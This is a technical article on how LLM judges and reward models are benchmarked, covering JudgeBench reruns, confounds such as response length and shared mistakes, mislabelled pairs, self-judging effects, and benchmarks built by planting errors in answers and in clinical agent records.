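o3-mini is an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and "low" and "high" are settings for how much it reasons. Going from low to high added 20 points on the reasoning questions but less than 5 on the knowledge questions. One likely explanation is that longer reasoning helps a judge work through a puzzle, but can't supply a fact it never learned.

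The five reward models scored between 59% and 64%, and four of them scored exactly 50% on coding, the score expected from guessing. Tan and colleagues were still impressed that a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while the same base model used as a judge scored 40.9%. But lucky guesses could raise the reward model's score more than the judge's. If the judge's guesses in the two orders were independent and it never called a tie, then without lucky guesses the reward model would be right on about 25% of the pairs and the judge on about 21%, so the real gap may be quite small.

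Several models trained specifically as judges scored far below 50%. Tan and colleagues describe these models as worse than random guessing, but the low scores came mostly from failures to give two consistent verdicts on a pair. PandaLM, which scored 13.1%, called a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts. JudgeLM-7B, which scored 25.1%, contradicted itself on about 60% of the pairs.

### Reruns and newer judges

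In October 2026, Li and colleagues reran the 350 pairs for their *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* with seven judges, some newer and some older. They gave credit for a pair only when the judge chose the right response in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 86.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.3%. GPT-4o scored 51.1%, one pair more than its plain-prompt result from 2024.

Earlier in the year, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on the same benchmark but scored a single verdict for each pair. Six judges appear in both studies:

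| Judge | Right in both orders, Li and colleagues | Right on a single showing, Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.7% | 67.6% |

The bottom three judges look equally good when each pair is shown only once, but GPT-4o is about 15 points ahead of the other two when a judge has to be right with the responses in both orders.

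The scoring rule explains only part of the difference between the columns. If a judge never calls a tie, its average accuracy over the two orders is the share of pairs it gets right in both, plus half the share on which it contradicts itself. Norman and colleagues found that swapping the responses changed about 25% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on JudgeBench. At that rate, its average accuracy of 66.4% would mean it got about 54% of pairs right in both orders, still 17 points above what Li and colleagues measured. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the prompts and settings. The scoring rule also can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did better under the stricter test. JudgeBench scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and scoring rule used.

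The strongest judges that Norman and colleagues tested came close to a perfect score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.2%. The researchers had switched off built-in reasoning for several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models' scores may understate what they can do.

The top two judges differ by about three pairs, and Cohen's kappa, a second measure in the same study, reverses their order. Kappa rescales agreement with the labels so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.875 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.841. If both measures covered the same pairs and allowed only two verdicts, they should almost always rank the judges in the same order. The percentages may therefore leave out some pairs, such as those a judge called a tie.

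Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also scored above 90%. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.5% for Kimi-K3, 90.9% for Qwen 3.6-27B and 71.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a held-out quarter of the pairs. These figures are consistent with a test set of 77 pairs, in which case each pair would be worth 1.3 points and the top two models would differ by only two pairs.

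Reward models have improved too. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 80.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, about the same as the 80.8% for Qwen3.5-27B used as a judge. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, measured 76.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model of the same generation, using 70% of the pairs and shortening some long responses to fit. After correcting for guessing, these scores imply that the reward model could identify the right response in 53–60% of the pairs, compared with 19–29% for the original five.

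Nandakishore also tested the simplest shortcut, always picking the longer response. It scored 46.7%, so a preference for length alone can't account for these results.

### Other tests that sample repeatedly

Repeated sampling can also produce pairs for questions without a single right answer. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes a test made from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that come with rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. One small model, Qwen3-8B, answers each question repeatedly, and a stronger model grades each response against the rubric. Sampling stops once two responses differ by at least 0.1 in score. The judge under test then chooses between the two without seeing the rubric.

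This extends same-model pairs to advice and explanations, where an answer checker would be of little use. But sampling until a gap appears will eventually produce a pair even when neither response is better, so the label can reflect only noise in the grades. Suppose all the responses to a question are equally good and each grade has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The grades of two responses would differ by 0.1 or more about 16% of the time. With five responses, at least one pair would differ by that much about 62% of the time. Grading the chosen pair again, and keeping it only if the gap remains, would remove many of these false pairs.

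Three other benchmarks offer more questions or different tasks. Their formats would suit repeated sampling, but that doesn't mean one model wrote both the right and wrong responses.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has a correctness section with 2,555 prompts and 32 responses to each, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). The prompts come from tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics, programming and following precise instructions. If m of the 32 responses to a prompt are right, a tester can form m × (32 − m) pairs of one right and one wrong response, or at most 256. The tester can also use all 32 for best-of-N selection, where a random pick is right with probability m/32.

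RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items. On most of them, a reward model has to rank one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with pairs.

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) covers only programming. Judges compare programs written from scratch, as well as attempts to repair faulty code and to write tests, two tasks that JudgeBench lacks. JudgeBench has only 73 coding pairs, including those that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, which is too few to compare judges on coding with much precision.

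A tester should check which model wrote each response before treating a score on any of these three as a same-model result. If a question has responses from several models, the tester can hold the model constant by keeping only pairs in which the same model wrote both responses.

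## What repeated sampling leaves uncontrolled

Sampling both responses from one model controls for which model wrote them, but the responses can still differ in much more than correctness. Researchers don't assign correctness to responses at random, as they assign a drug to patients in a trial. The same random draws that lead a model to a wrong answer also affect how long the response is, which method it uses and how sure it sounds.

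Suppose a model has to count the ways to seat six people around a round table. In one run it fixes one person's seat, multiplies 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and answers 120 in four lines. In another it starts listing arrangements, loses track, restarts twice and answers 144. A judge that prefers short, confident responses picks the correct one without checking the math.

### Wrong responses are often longer

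In JudgeBench, the length of a response says little about whether it is right. Tan and colleagues report an average of 562 tokens for the right responses and 561 for the wrong ones. Li and colleagues, in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, also found no pattern within individual pairs, which equal averages alone would not rule out. In 169 of the 350 pairs, the two responses were within about 15% of each other in length. In the other 181, the right response was longer 49.7% of the time.

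GPT-4o wrote those pairs, and its solutions are fairly short. Models that reason at length can produce much larger length gaps between right and wrong responses, which matters to anyone who rebuilds the test with a newer generator. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports an experiment in which two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 each answered 150 mathematics problems ten times. The researchers kept only the problems with both right and wrong answers, as a tester building same-model pairs would. Wrong responses were longer than right ones to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other, about ten times the length of a whole JudgeBench response.

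Other studies also find that wrong responses are longer, but they compare responses across problems. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), wrong responses on the MATH dataset averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports that the ten best models it tested on chemistry questions wrote longer responses when they failed. Hard problems get longer responses and more wrong ones, so part of these gaps comes from differences in difficulty and would disappear within a pair, where both responses answer the same problem.

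Some long responses are wrong only because they hit the token limit before reaching an answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) rules this out as the sole cause of the link between length and error, since the link holds for nearly all its models at lengths well below the limit. A tester should still discard responses that were cut off.

Wording can differ too. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared responses to the same question from two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and found more hedging, and more phrases typical of thinking aloud, in the wrong ones. Longer responses have room for more of these phrases, so a tester should count them per 1,000 tokens before treating hedging as a cue separate from length.

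Much of the length gap may disappear if the tester shows the judge only the final write-up and not the reasoning before it.

The tester can also match the responses on length by choosing, for each question, the pair with the smallest difference in length. With a reasoning model, this may select unusual responses, such as wrong ones that are short for that model. A less restrictive option is to keep as many pairs in which the right response is longer as pairs in which it is shorter, so that a judge that goes only by length gets 50% accuracy.

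GPT-6 Astra scored 94.1% on the 169 JudgeBench pairs whose two responses are similar in length and 93.1% on all 350 pairs, so a preference for length can't explain its high score. JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a verdict and its probability, scored 75.1% on the similar-length pairs and 78.6% overall.

### Some mistakes look familiar

On some questions, nearly all of the generator's wrong answers contain the same mistake. A judge with similar training may accept that mistake for the same reason the generator made it.

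Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found shared mistakes of this kind in programs that pass a task's original tests but fail a larger set. Three small models from different developers sometimes produced the same characteristic wrong output, even before Zhang trained them on such tasks. On six of the eleven tasks Zhang examined where this happened, every program from the untrained models that passed the original tests but failed the larger set gave that output. Zhang describes this as a minority pattern among the tasks that several models fail.

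Suppose the generator answers a question correctly 80% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A judge that relies on familiarity, picking whichever answer the generator gives more often, is right on every pair from this question without checking either answer. If the generator instead gives the correct answer 20% of the time and the wrong one 80% of the time, the same judge is wrong on every pair.

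To check for this, the tester can record how often each final answer appears among the samples and report the judge's accuracy separately for pairs where the right answer was more common and pairs where the wrong answer was. Accuracy on the second group is more informative, because neither familiarity nor solving the question the way the generator usually does will help the judge there. This check needs more than five samples, because even with a success rate of 80%, the wrong answer would be more common in about 9% of the five-sample sets that contain both.

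### Right answers can rest on bad reasoning

Answer checkers for mathematics and multiple-choice questions usually test only the final answer. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people also read the reasoning. Models gave the right final answer to 117 of 146 olympiad-type problems, but the reasoning was sound in only 58 of those 117 (49.6%). In one group of 31 problems, 13 answers were right, but none had sound reasoning.

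*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases by what went wrong. Sometimes the error doesn't affect the answer, or an unproved assumption happens to hold in the case that matters. In other cases, an unsound derivation gives the correct number by coincidence, or the correct expression appears after steps that don't lead to it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which a model assumes three values of a function without justification and uses them to reach the right answer.

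A response that reaches the right answer by luck may be paired with one that reasons well for twenty lines and then gets the last subtraction wrong. The label marks the lucky response as better. A judge could reasonably prefer the other, especially if its instructions ask for valid reasoning as well as factual correctness, as those of Li and colleagues do. The test would then count that choice as an error, even though the judge followed its instructions.

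On multiple-choice questions, a response can also be correct by luck. JudgeBench prompts the generator to take its best guess on these questions if it can't work out the answer. A model that guessed blindly among ten options would get at least one right answer in five samples 41% of the time, and those questions would pass the filter. Real guesses are less random, but some of the 154 knowledge pairs may well consist of a lucky guess and an unlucky one.

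The tester can have someone read the reasoning in a sample of the right responses and report how much of it is sound. If much of it is unsound, the tester should either tell the judge in its instructions that only the final answer counts or drop the pairs whose right response reaches its answer through unsound reasoning.

### Mislabelled pairs

JudgeBench's second checker catches answers that the first one misread, but it uses the same answer key, so if the key is wrong, both checkers give the same wrong label.

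Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for bad labels by comparing the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. They model the probability that a model with ability θ agrees with an item's label as

c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The value c is the level of agreement at very low ability, and d is the level at very high ability. They fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, then models are less likely to agree with the label the stronger they are, and the item is flagged as suspect.

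| JudgeBench category | Pairs analysed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 97 | 14 (14%) |
| Reasoning | 66 | 3 (5%) |
| Mathematics | 41 | 3 (7%) |
| Coding | 37 | 1 (3%) |

Land and Bikel found that errors in the answer key of MMLU-Pro, the source of the knowledge pairs, carry over into later benchmarks. They flagged items where strong models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Flagged items still need review, because strong models can make the same plausible mistake. Across all seven benchmarks they checked, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer. GPT-5.4 is also a strong model, so it may share the mistakes that caused the flags.

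Li and colleagues had a team member review every JudgeBench pair that GPT-6 Astra or JEV had got wrong, without seeing the labels or verdicts. A language model reviewed the same pairs, and one of the researchers decided where the two disagreed. They report that, of the 24 pairs GPT-6 Astra got wrong, the human decision confirmed the label on five and contradicted it on two. The reviewers couldn't pick a winner on the remaining 17, often because both responses seemed acceptable.

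The two audits are consistent if most of the suspect pairs are ambiguous and only a few have plainly wrong labels. A judge that guessed on those 17 pairs, agreed with the reviewers on the two disputed labels and got every other pair right would score about 97%, so differences between judges near that level are weak evidence of which one is better.

Label errors tend to be more common among the pairs that judges find hardest. *RankJudge* (2026) describes a human audit of 120 pairs of conversations with deliberately inserted flaws. Noisy and ambiguous pairs were rare overall and became more common only among the hardest, so the benchmark leaves out the hardest 5% when scoring. This makes the labels cleaner but also removes some of the pairs that best separate strong judges. Reviewing the hardest pairs by hand takes more work but keeps those with clear, correct labels.

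In programming, the checker can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. The MBPP tasks that Zhang used come with about three tests each, which wrong programs often pass. An extended version has about 105 tests per task, but some reject correct code. Zhang audited 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extended ones, and could confirm a real bug in only 47.6% of them.

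### The same judge scores differently on another model's pairs

Because only inconsistently answered questions survive, the test covers what this particular generator half knows. Another generator would have selected different questions.

Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same procedure. It contains 154 knowledge pairs, 51 reasoning pairs, 34 mathematics pairs and 31 coding pairs. Both generators then judged both sets:

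| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% | 2.7 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% | 19.5 points |
| Average | 60.4% | 49.4% | 11.1 points |

The two judges' scores drop by 11.1 points on average, which suggests that Claude's pairs are harder. But Claude's score drops by 16.8 points more than GPT-4o's. The two drops would be equal if a score depended only on how good the judge is and how hard the set is. Statisticians call the difference between the two drops an interaction between judge and set.

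Comparing the judges within each set gives the same 16.8 points, the sum of Claude's 7.7-point lead on GPT-4o's pairs and GPT-4o's 9.1-point lead on Claude's pairs. If each judge's score drops by the same amount on its own pairs, that drop is half the total, or 8.4 points. Four scores aren't enough to confirm that the drops are equal, though. If only Claude had trouble with its own pairs, its drop would be the full 16.8 points, and the sets would differ in difficulty by just 2.7 points.

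Other results suggest that the two sets really do differ in difficulty. Tan and colleagues found similar gaps for models that had written neither set. Li and colleagues later averaged JEV's verdicts over both response orders, and it scored 81.3% on 270 of GPT-4o's pairs and 70.9% on 170 of Claude's. The gap has vanished for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 93.1% on GPT-4o's pairs and 94.7% on those same 170 pairs by Claude.

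Chance alone is unlikely to explain the interaction. The margin of error is about ±11 points if the four scores are treated as independent, and probably smaller because both judges saw the same pairs. The difference in category mix between the two sets of pairs explains little of the interaction. Weighting the category scores on GPT-4o's pairs to match the mix in Claude's set lowers GPT-4o's score by 1.2 points and Claude's by 0.5.

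The bigger difficulty is that the two sets mostly contain different questions. Li and colleagues found that only 91 of Claude's 270 pairs share a question with GPT-4o's set. When asked directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve 64.6% of the questions in GPT-4o's set, almost exactly its score when judging that set. Claude's own set consists entirely of questions it had answered wrong at least once. That could lower its score even if its own writing were no harder for it to judge.

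Separating the two explanations would take pairs from both generators on the same questions. The 91 shared questions are too few, because an interaction measured on them would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Until someone runs a larger comparison, the safest course is to build sets of pairs from several generators, report a score for each set, and exclude the set a judge generated itself when ranking that judge against others.

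### A crossed test with faulty programs

Zhang also tested two models as both generators and judges, following a plan fixed in advance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro each wrote four programs for each of 378 MBPP tasks. Zhang kept the programs that passed the original tests, 1,442 from DeepSeek and 1,285 from MiMo. Programs that then failed the extended tests counted as wrong, 217 from DeepSeek and 175 from MiMo. Each model read every program in both pools, without running it, and estimated the probability that it was correct.

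The score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Judge | DeepSeek's programs | MiMo's programs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.617 | 0.591 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.592 | 0.639 |

Both judges do slightly better on their own programs than on the other's, the opposite of the JudgeBench result. Within each pool, the judge that wrote the programs also does better than the other judge, by 0.025 on DeepSeek's programs and 0.048 on MiMo's. Each gap on its own is compatible with zero, but their sum, 0.073, has a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.134, so it is probably not due to chance.

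Zhang leaves the cause unresolved. The planned main comparison was whether MiMo separates DeepSeek's programs better than DeepSeek does, and the interval for the difference runs from 0.090 worse to 0.040 better. Even a precise result near zero would have been ambiguous, because DeepSeek could be worse at judging its own work but better at reading code in general, and the two effects could cancel out. Adding the gaps from both pools removes general differences in reading ability, but the sum still can't show whether a judge benefits from having written the programs or whether each pool happens to suit one judge in style or difficulty.

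These scores are also weak evidence of how well a judge can choose between two programs for the same task. DeepSeek had at least one wrong program on 65 tasks. On 47 of them, every program that passed the original tests was wrong, and these tasks account for 184 of its 217 wrong programs. Only the other 18 tasks could supply pairs of a right and a wrong program from the same model. A judge could reach 0.6 by recognising which tasks tend to produce wrong programs, without being able to tell a good program from a bad one.

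The labels may also be unreliable. If the extended tests reject as much correct code here as they seem to in the audit of small models' programs, many programs labelled wrong may be right, which would pull every score towards 0.5.

A difference in design may explain why the two studies point in opposite directions. For each generator, Tan and colleagues selected the questions it answered inconsistently, while Zhang gave both generators the same 378 tasks. If JudgeBench's penalty for models judging their own responses comes mainly from that selection, it should largely disappear when the generators share the same tasks, as it does in Zhang's study. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and scoring, so this explanation is far from settled and needs testing.

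### Baselines that ignore correctness

Zhang's study also shows why a judge's score needs a baseline. Ranking the programs by length alone gave an AUC of 0.655 on DeepSeek's pool and 0.674 on MiMo's, after the removal of a few tasks. Neither judge matched the length ranking on either pool. An AUC of 0.64 is therefore no evidence that a judge can find bugs, though the judges didn't necessarily rely on length and might have scored higher if they had. GPT-5.6 beat the length baseline on the same programs, with 0.756 and 0.744, but Zhang treats that single session as only a tentative indication, partly because the model had earlier reviewed some of the project's files.

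Length probably predicts correctness there partly because harder tasks need longer programs and produce more wrong ones. Same-model pairs remove this difference between tasks because both responses answer the same question. Length can still predict correctness within a question, as it does for the reasoning models, so testers should report the accuracy of always picking the longer response and of always picking the shorter one, with separate figures for each category. If right answers tend to be longer in history and shorter in algebra, the two patterns can cancel out in the overall figures and still help a judge that has learned both.

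A response-only baseline can detect cues beyond length. The tester trains a simple classifier on features such as length, hedging words, headings and the number of restarts, without showing it the question, and then tests it on pairs from questions not used in training. If it scores 65%, a judge could also score 65% on those pairs using surface cues alone. A strong language model is a poor choice of classifier because it can often work out the question from the response and then check the answer.

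Beating such a baseline overall doesn't show that a judge ignores the cue. Suppose the shorter response is right in 65% of pairs. A judge that is right on 90% of those pairs and 33% of the rest scores about 70%, five points above the baseline. But it fails on most of the pairs where the longer response is right, so its accuracy on those pairs is the figure to report.

Suspect labels can also be used to check for contamination, since a model that agrees with labels that better models reject may have been trained on the benchmark or on data derived from it. On the preference benchmarks, Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels their method had flagged, compared with 38% for other reward models. They couldn't test whether contamination explains this because the training data isn't public. Few of the flagged items come from JudgeBench.

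### Several pairs from one question

Sampling makes extra pairs easy to produce. Ten right and ten wrong responses to one question give 100 pairs, but a judge that can answer the question correctly will get nearly all of them right, and one that makes the same mistake as the generator may get nearly all of them wrong. These pairs therefore provide much less information than 100 pairs from different questions.

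If each question contributes n pairs and the judge's results on two pairs from the same question have a correlation of r, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) × r

If a test uses 1,000 pairs, 25 from each of 40 questions, and r = 0.3, the factor is 8.2, so the test is about as precise as one with 122 independent pairs. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is 8.9 points. A calculation that ignored the dependence between pairs from the same question would give 3.1 points.

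The usual remedy is to resample whole questions when computing the interval. The tester draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each question together, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. Li and colleagues used 2,000 repetitions, and Zhang used 10,000. Pooling JudgeBench's two sets also calls for keeping each question's pairs together, because a question that appears in both sets doesn't provide two independent tests of a judge.

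## Errors planted by minimal edits

To make two responses that differ in little besides correctness, a tester can insert an error into a correct response. Nearly all the text stays the same, which repeated sampling can't achieve, and the tester knows what the error is and where it is. But planted errors may not resemble those in the responses a judge evaluates in practice.

### Making the edit

The procedure has four steps:

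1. Take a response and confirm that it is correct.
2. Change one fact, one step of the reasoning or one qualification, and leave the rest alone.
3. Confirm that the edited response is now wrong.
4. Show the judge both responses, or have it grade each one separately.

Suppose the original reads "Ibuprofen usually relieves this pain because it reduces inflammation, but people with kidney disease should avoid it." Deleting the warning makes the advice unsafe without changing any other words.

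Testers can also plant errors in answers to questions that a model gets right every time, whereas with repeated sampling they have to discard such questions. Because testers choose the errors, they can plant equal numbers of each kind and see which kinds a judge misses.

### Checking that the edit worked

Step 3 can fail unnoticed when a language model writes the wrong answers. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a Turkish and English test set in which one length setting governed both the judging and the writing of wrong answers. That setting cut one model's wrong answers down to a few words, so a judge could reject them without knowing anything about the question. If the wrong answer is a small edit of a correct one, a program can catch such failures by comparing the two texts, and in Ballı's trial it caught all of them. But the comparison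 doesn't show whether the new text is false.

Deleting a fact completely is hard. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from notes of medical consultations and found that 32% of the candidate facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed verification, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

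An edit can also introduce an error that makes no practical difference. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted single errors in answers to medical questions and had 12 clinical reviewers read 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The two reviewers agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs.

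Farrow and colleagues didn't verify that the original answers were free of errors. This is mainly a problem when a judge grades each version separately, because an objection to the original may be justified. It has little effect when a judge compares the two versions, since the edited one still has an extra error.

### JUDGEREVA's four kinds of error

For *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li and colleagues built JUDGEREVA, a test with 2,092 planted errors. The questions cover medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. GPT-4o expanded the correct multiple-choice answers into explanations of three to five sentences. It then wrote a flawed counterpart to each correct answer, using one of four kinds of error, with 523 items of each kind:

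- Fabrication adds a plausible but unsupported claim, such as an invented statistic.
- Reversal flips one logical relationship, such as cause and effect.
- Overclaim removes the hedging, so that "usually relieves" becomes "always relieves".
- Omission deletes a condition that the answer needs, such as the warning about kidney disease.

A separate GPT-4o call rated how subtle each error was from 1 to 5, where 5 means that spotting it takes expert knowledge. GPT-4o rewrote answers that scored below 4, up to three times. After that, 431 items still scored below 4, including almost half of the omissions. One of the researchers read all 431 and confirmed that each contained its planted error. Leaving these items out changes no judge's score on any measure by more than 2.4 points.

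Li and colleagues don't describe any such reading of the other 1,661 items. That is a weakness, because if GPT-4o failed to introduce an error, the answer could easily pass as one with a very subtle error. Their checks also don't measure how much text the two answers share, so some edits may be far from minimal.

These are the scores on the full set, averaged over both orders of the responses, so guessing gives 50%:

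| Judge | Fabrication | Reversal | Overclaim | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 88% | 94% | 95% |

The judges' ranking on omissions is almost the reverse of their ranking on fabrications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on fabrications and last on omissions. Each category has 523 pairs, so its deficit of six points or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

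Length may explain part of this. Deleting a condition usually makes an answer shorter, so a judge that prefers longer answers can get omission pairs right without detecting the omission. In another part of the test, Li and colleagues padded the wrong answers to about twice their length. The judges that did worst on the padded pairs tended to do best on omissions (rank correlation −0.75).

### The hard subset

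Most scores on the full set are above 90%, which leaves little room to compare strong judges. Keeping only the items that some judge got wrong makes the test harder. Li and colleagues did this with 245 items, but the choice of items then depends on the mistakes of the same judges being tested.

They therefore built another hard subset without using the judges' verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the wrong one. It succeeded in 139 of 288 attempts.

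| Judge | All 139 pairs | Fabrication (39 pairs) | Reversal and overclaim (70 pairs) | Omission (30 pairs) | 95% interval for omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 90.7% | 36.7% | 23–52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 71.8% | 87.1% | 38.3% | 23–53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 66.7% | 87.9% | 38.3% | 22–53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% | 76.9% | 82.1% | 33.3% | 18–48% |
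| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 42–72% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 42.3% | 79.3% | 36.7% | 23–52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 64.3% | 51.7% | 38–65% |

The column for reversal and overclaim is a calculation from the published figures.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads overall but scores only 36.7% on omissions, meaning it chose the incomplete answer in about 63% of its verdicts. This is less surprising given how Gemini altered the pairs. The correct answer now contains a small mistake, while the incomplete one may contain only true statements, and more of them. Choosing between them requires weighing a missing condition against a visible flaw, and Li and colleagues don't describe checking whether people would still prefer the original.

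The subset has 30 omission pairs, too few to rank the judges on omissions. Llama's interval overlaps Sonnet's, and the rank correlation between overall accuracy and omission accuracy is only −0.33 across seven judges. The subset supports the claim that a high overall score doesn't guarantee a high score on omissions. The full set is better evidence that Sonnet is particularly weak on them.

Judges have more trouble with omissions when they can't see the complete answer. In a JUDGEREVA pair, the missing condition appears in the other response. Fox and colleagues instead had one judge model, in eight different setups, score each medical note separately against a transcript of the consultation. Counting ties as half, the setups scored notes with added or altered content below their clean versions in 79–94% of pairs, but notes with omissions in only 50–63%.

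The judge did somewhat better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. With one version of this method, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones.

### Errors in clinical agents' records

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system. Each record contains the agent's requests, the system's responses, and the agent's reasoning and final answer. Ghafouri started with 193 correct records, 137 from real agent runs and 56 from scripts. The agent runs had to pass the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker.

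Planting one error at a time produced 416 faulty records. Six open-weight judges read each record separately and said whether it contained an error. With the whole record visible, they detected these shares on average:

| Planted error | Faulty records | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% |
| Required laboratory test skipped | 38 | 95% |
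| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% |
| Action reported as done but never submitted | 60 | 80% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 78% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49% |
| All | 416 | 84% |

A judge that flags everything detects every error, so a detection rate should be compared with how often the judge flags the correct originals. Ghafouri subtracts the share of originals a judge flags from the share of faulty copies it flags. For skipped tests, this difference is at most 74 points, so judges that flagged 95% of the faulty copies must also have flagged at least about a fifth of the originals.

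Ghafouri also varied what the judges could see. The figures below are for judges told to check every step, with the differences in percentage points:

| What the judge sees | Difference, final answer unchanged | Difference, final answer changed | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| Also the system's responses | 81 | 68 | 7% |
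| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

If an agent skips a laboratory test but gives the same final answer, a judge that sees only the answer reads the same text as it would if the agent had run the test. Any difference between its verdicts is therefore noise, however many faulty records it flags. The paired measure comes from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a similar study of a simulated customer support desk. In that study, one judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of four types it could not see.

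Giving judges access to the system's responses reduced false alarms the most. Without them, a judge has nothing to check a reported value against. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered detection of misreported values by 18 points.

The judges also traded off missed errors and false alarms differently. With the whole record visible, gpt-oss 120B detected 96% of the errors and flagged 14% of the correct records, while gpt-oss 20B detected 71% and flagged 1%. False alarms matter a lot when errors are rare. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of records were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be about real errors.

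A judge can also miss an error if its instructions focus on other things. Farrow and colleagues had language models grade their edited answers against the fixed criteria that come with medical benchmarks. These criteria often don't mention the detail the edit changed, such as a dose. The most common result was a tie with the original. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in 59.9% of pairs, counting each tie as half a win, while a grader that ignored the error would get 50%.

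### Traces of the edit

Only the wrong response in these pairs has a planted edit, so any sign of editing also reveals which response is wrong. A new sentence may clash in tone with the ones around it, or a changed number may contradict a later line. A judge could reject the response for this mismatch without finding the error.

Some planted errors do leave such traces. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant contradictions in machine learning papers and asked people to rate 50 of the contradictions. The raters found that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty records, the agent refunds the wrong amount but its reply still states the right one, because the edit didn't change the reply. When Mohammadi ran a real agent, all 20 of its replies about refunds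 stated the amount it had refunded.

Ghafouri checked for such effects by making harmless edits to 60 correct records, either reordering the fields of a request or adding a trailing zero to a number. These edits had little effect on the judges. That rules out a reaction to trivial differences in format, but reordering two fields leaves far fewer signs of editing than rewriting a clinical claim does.

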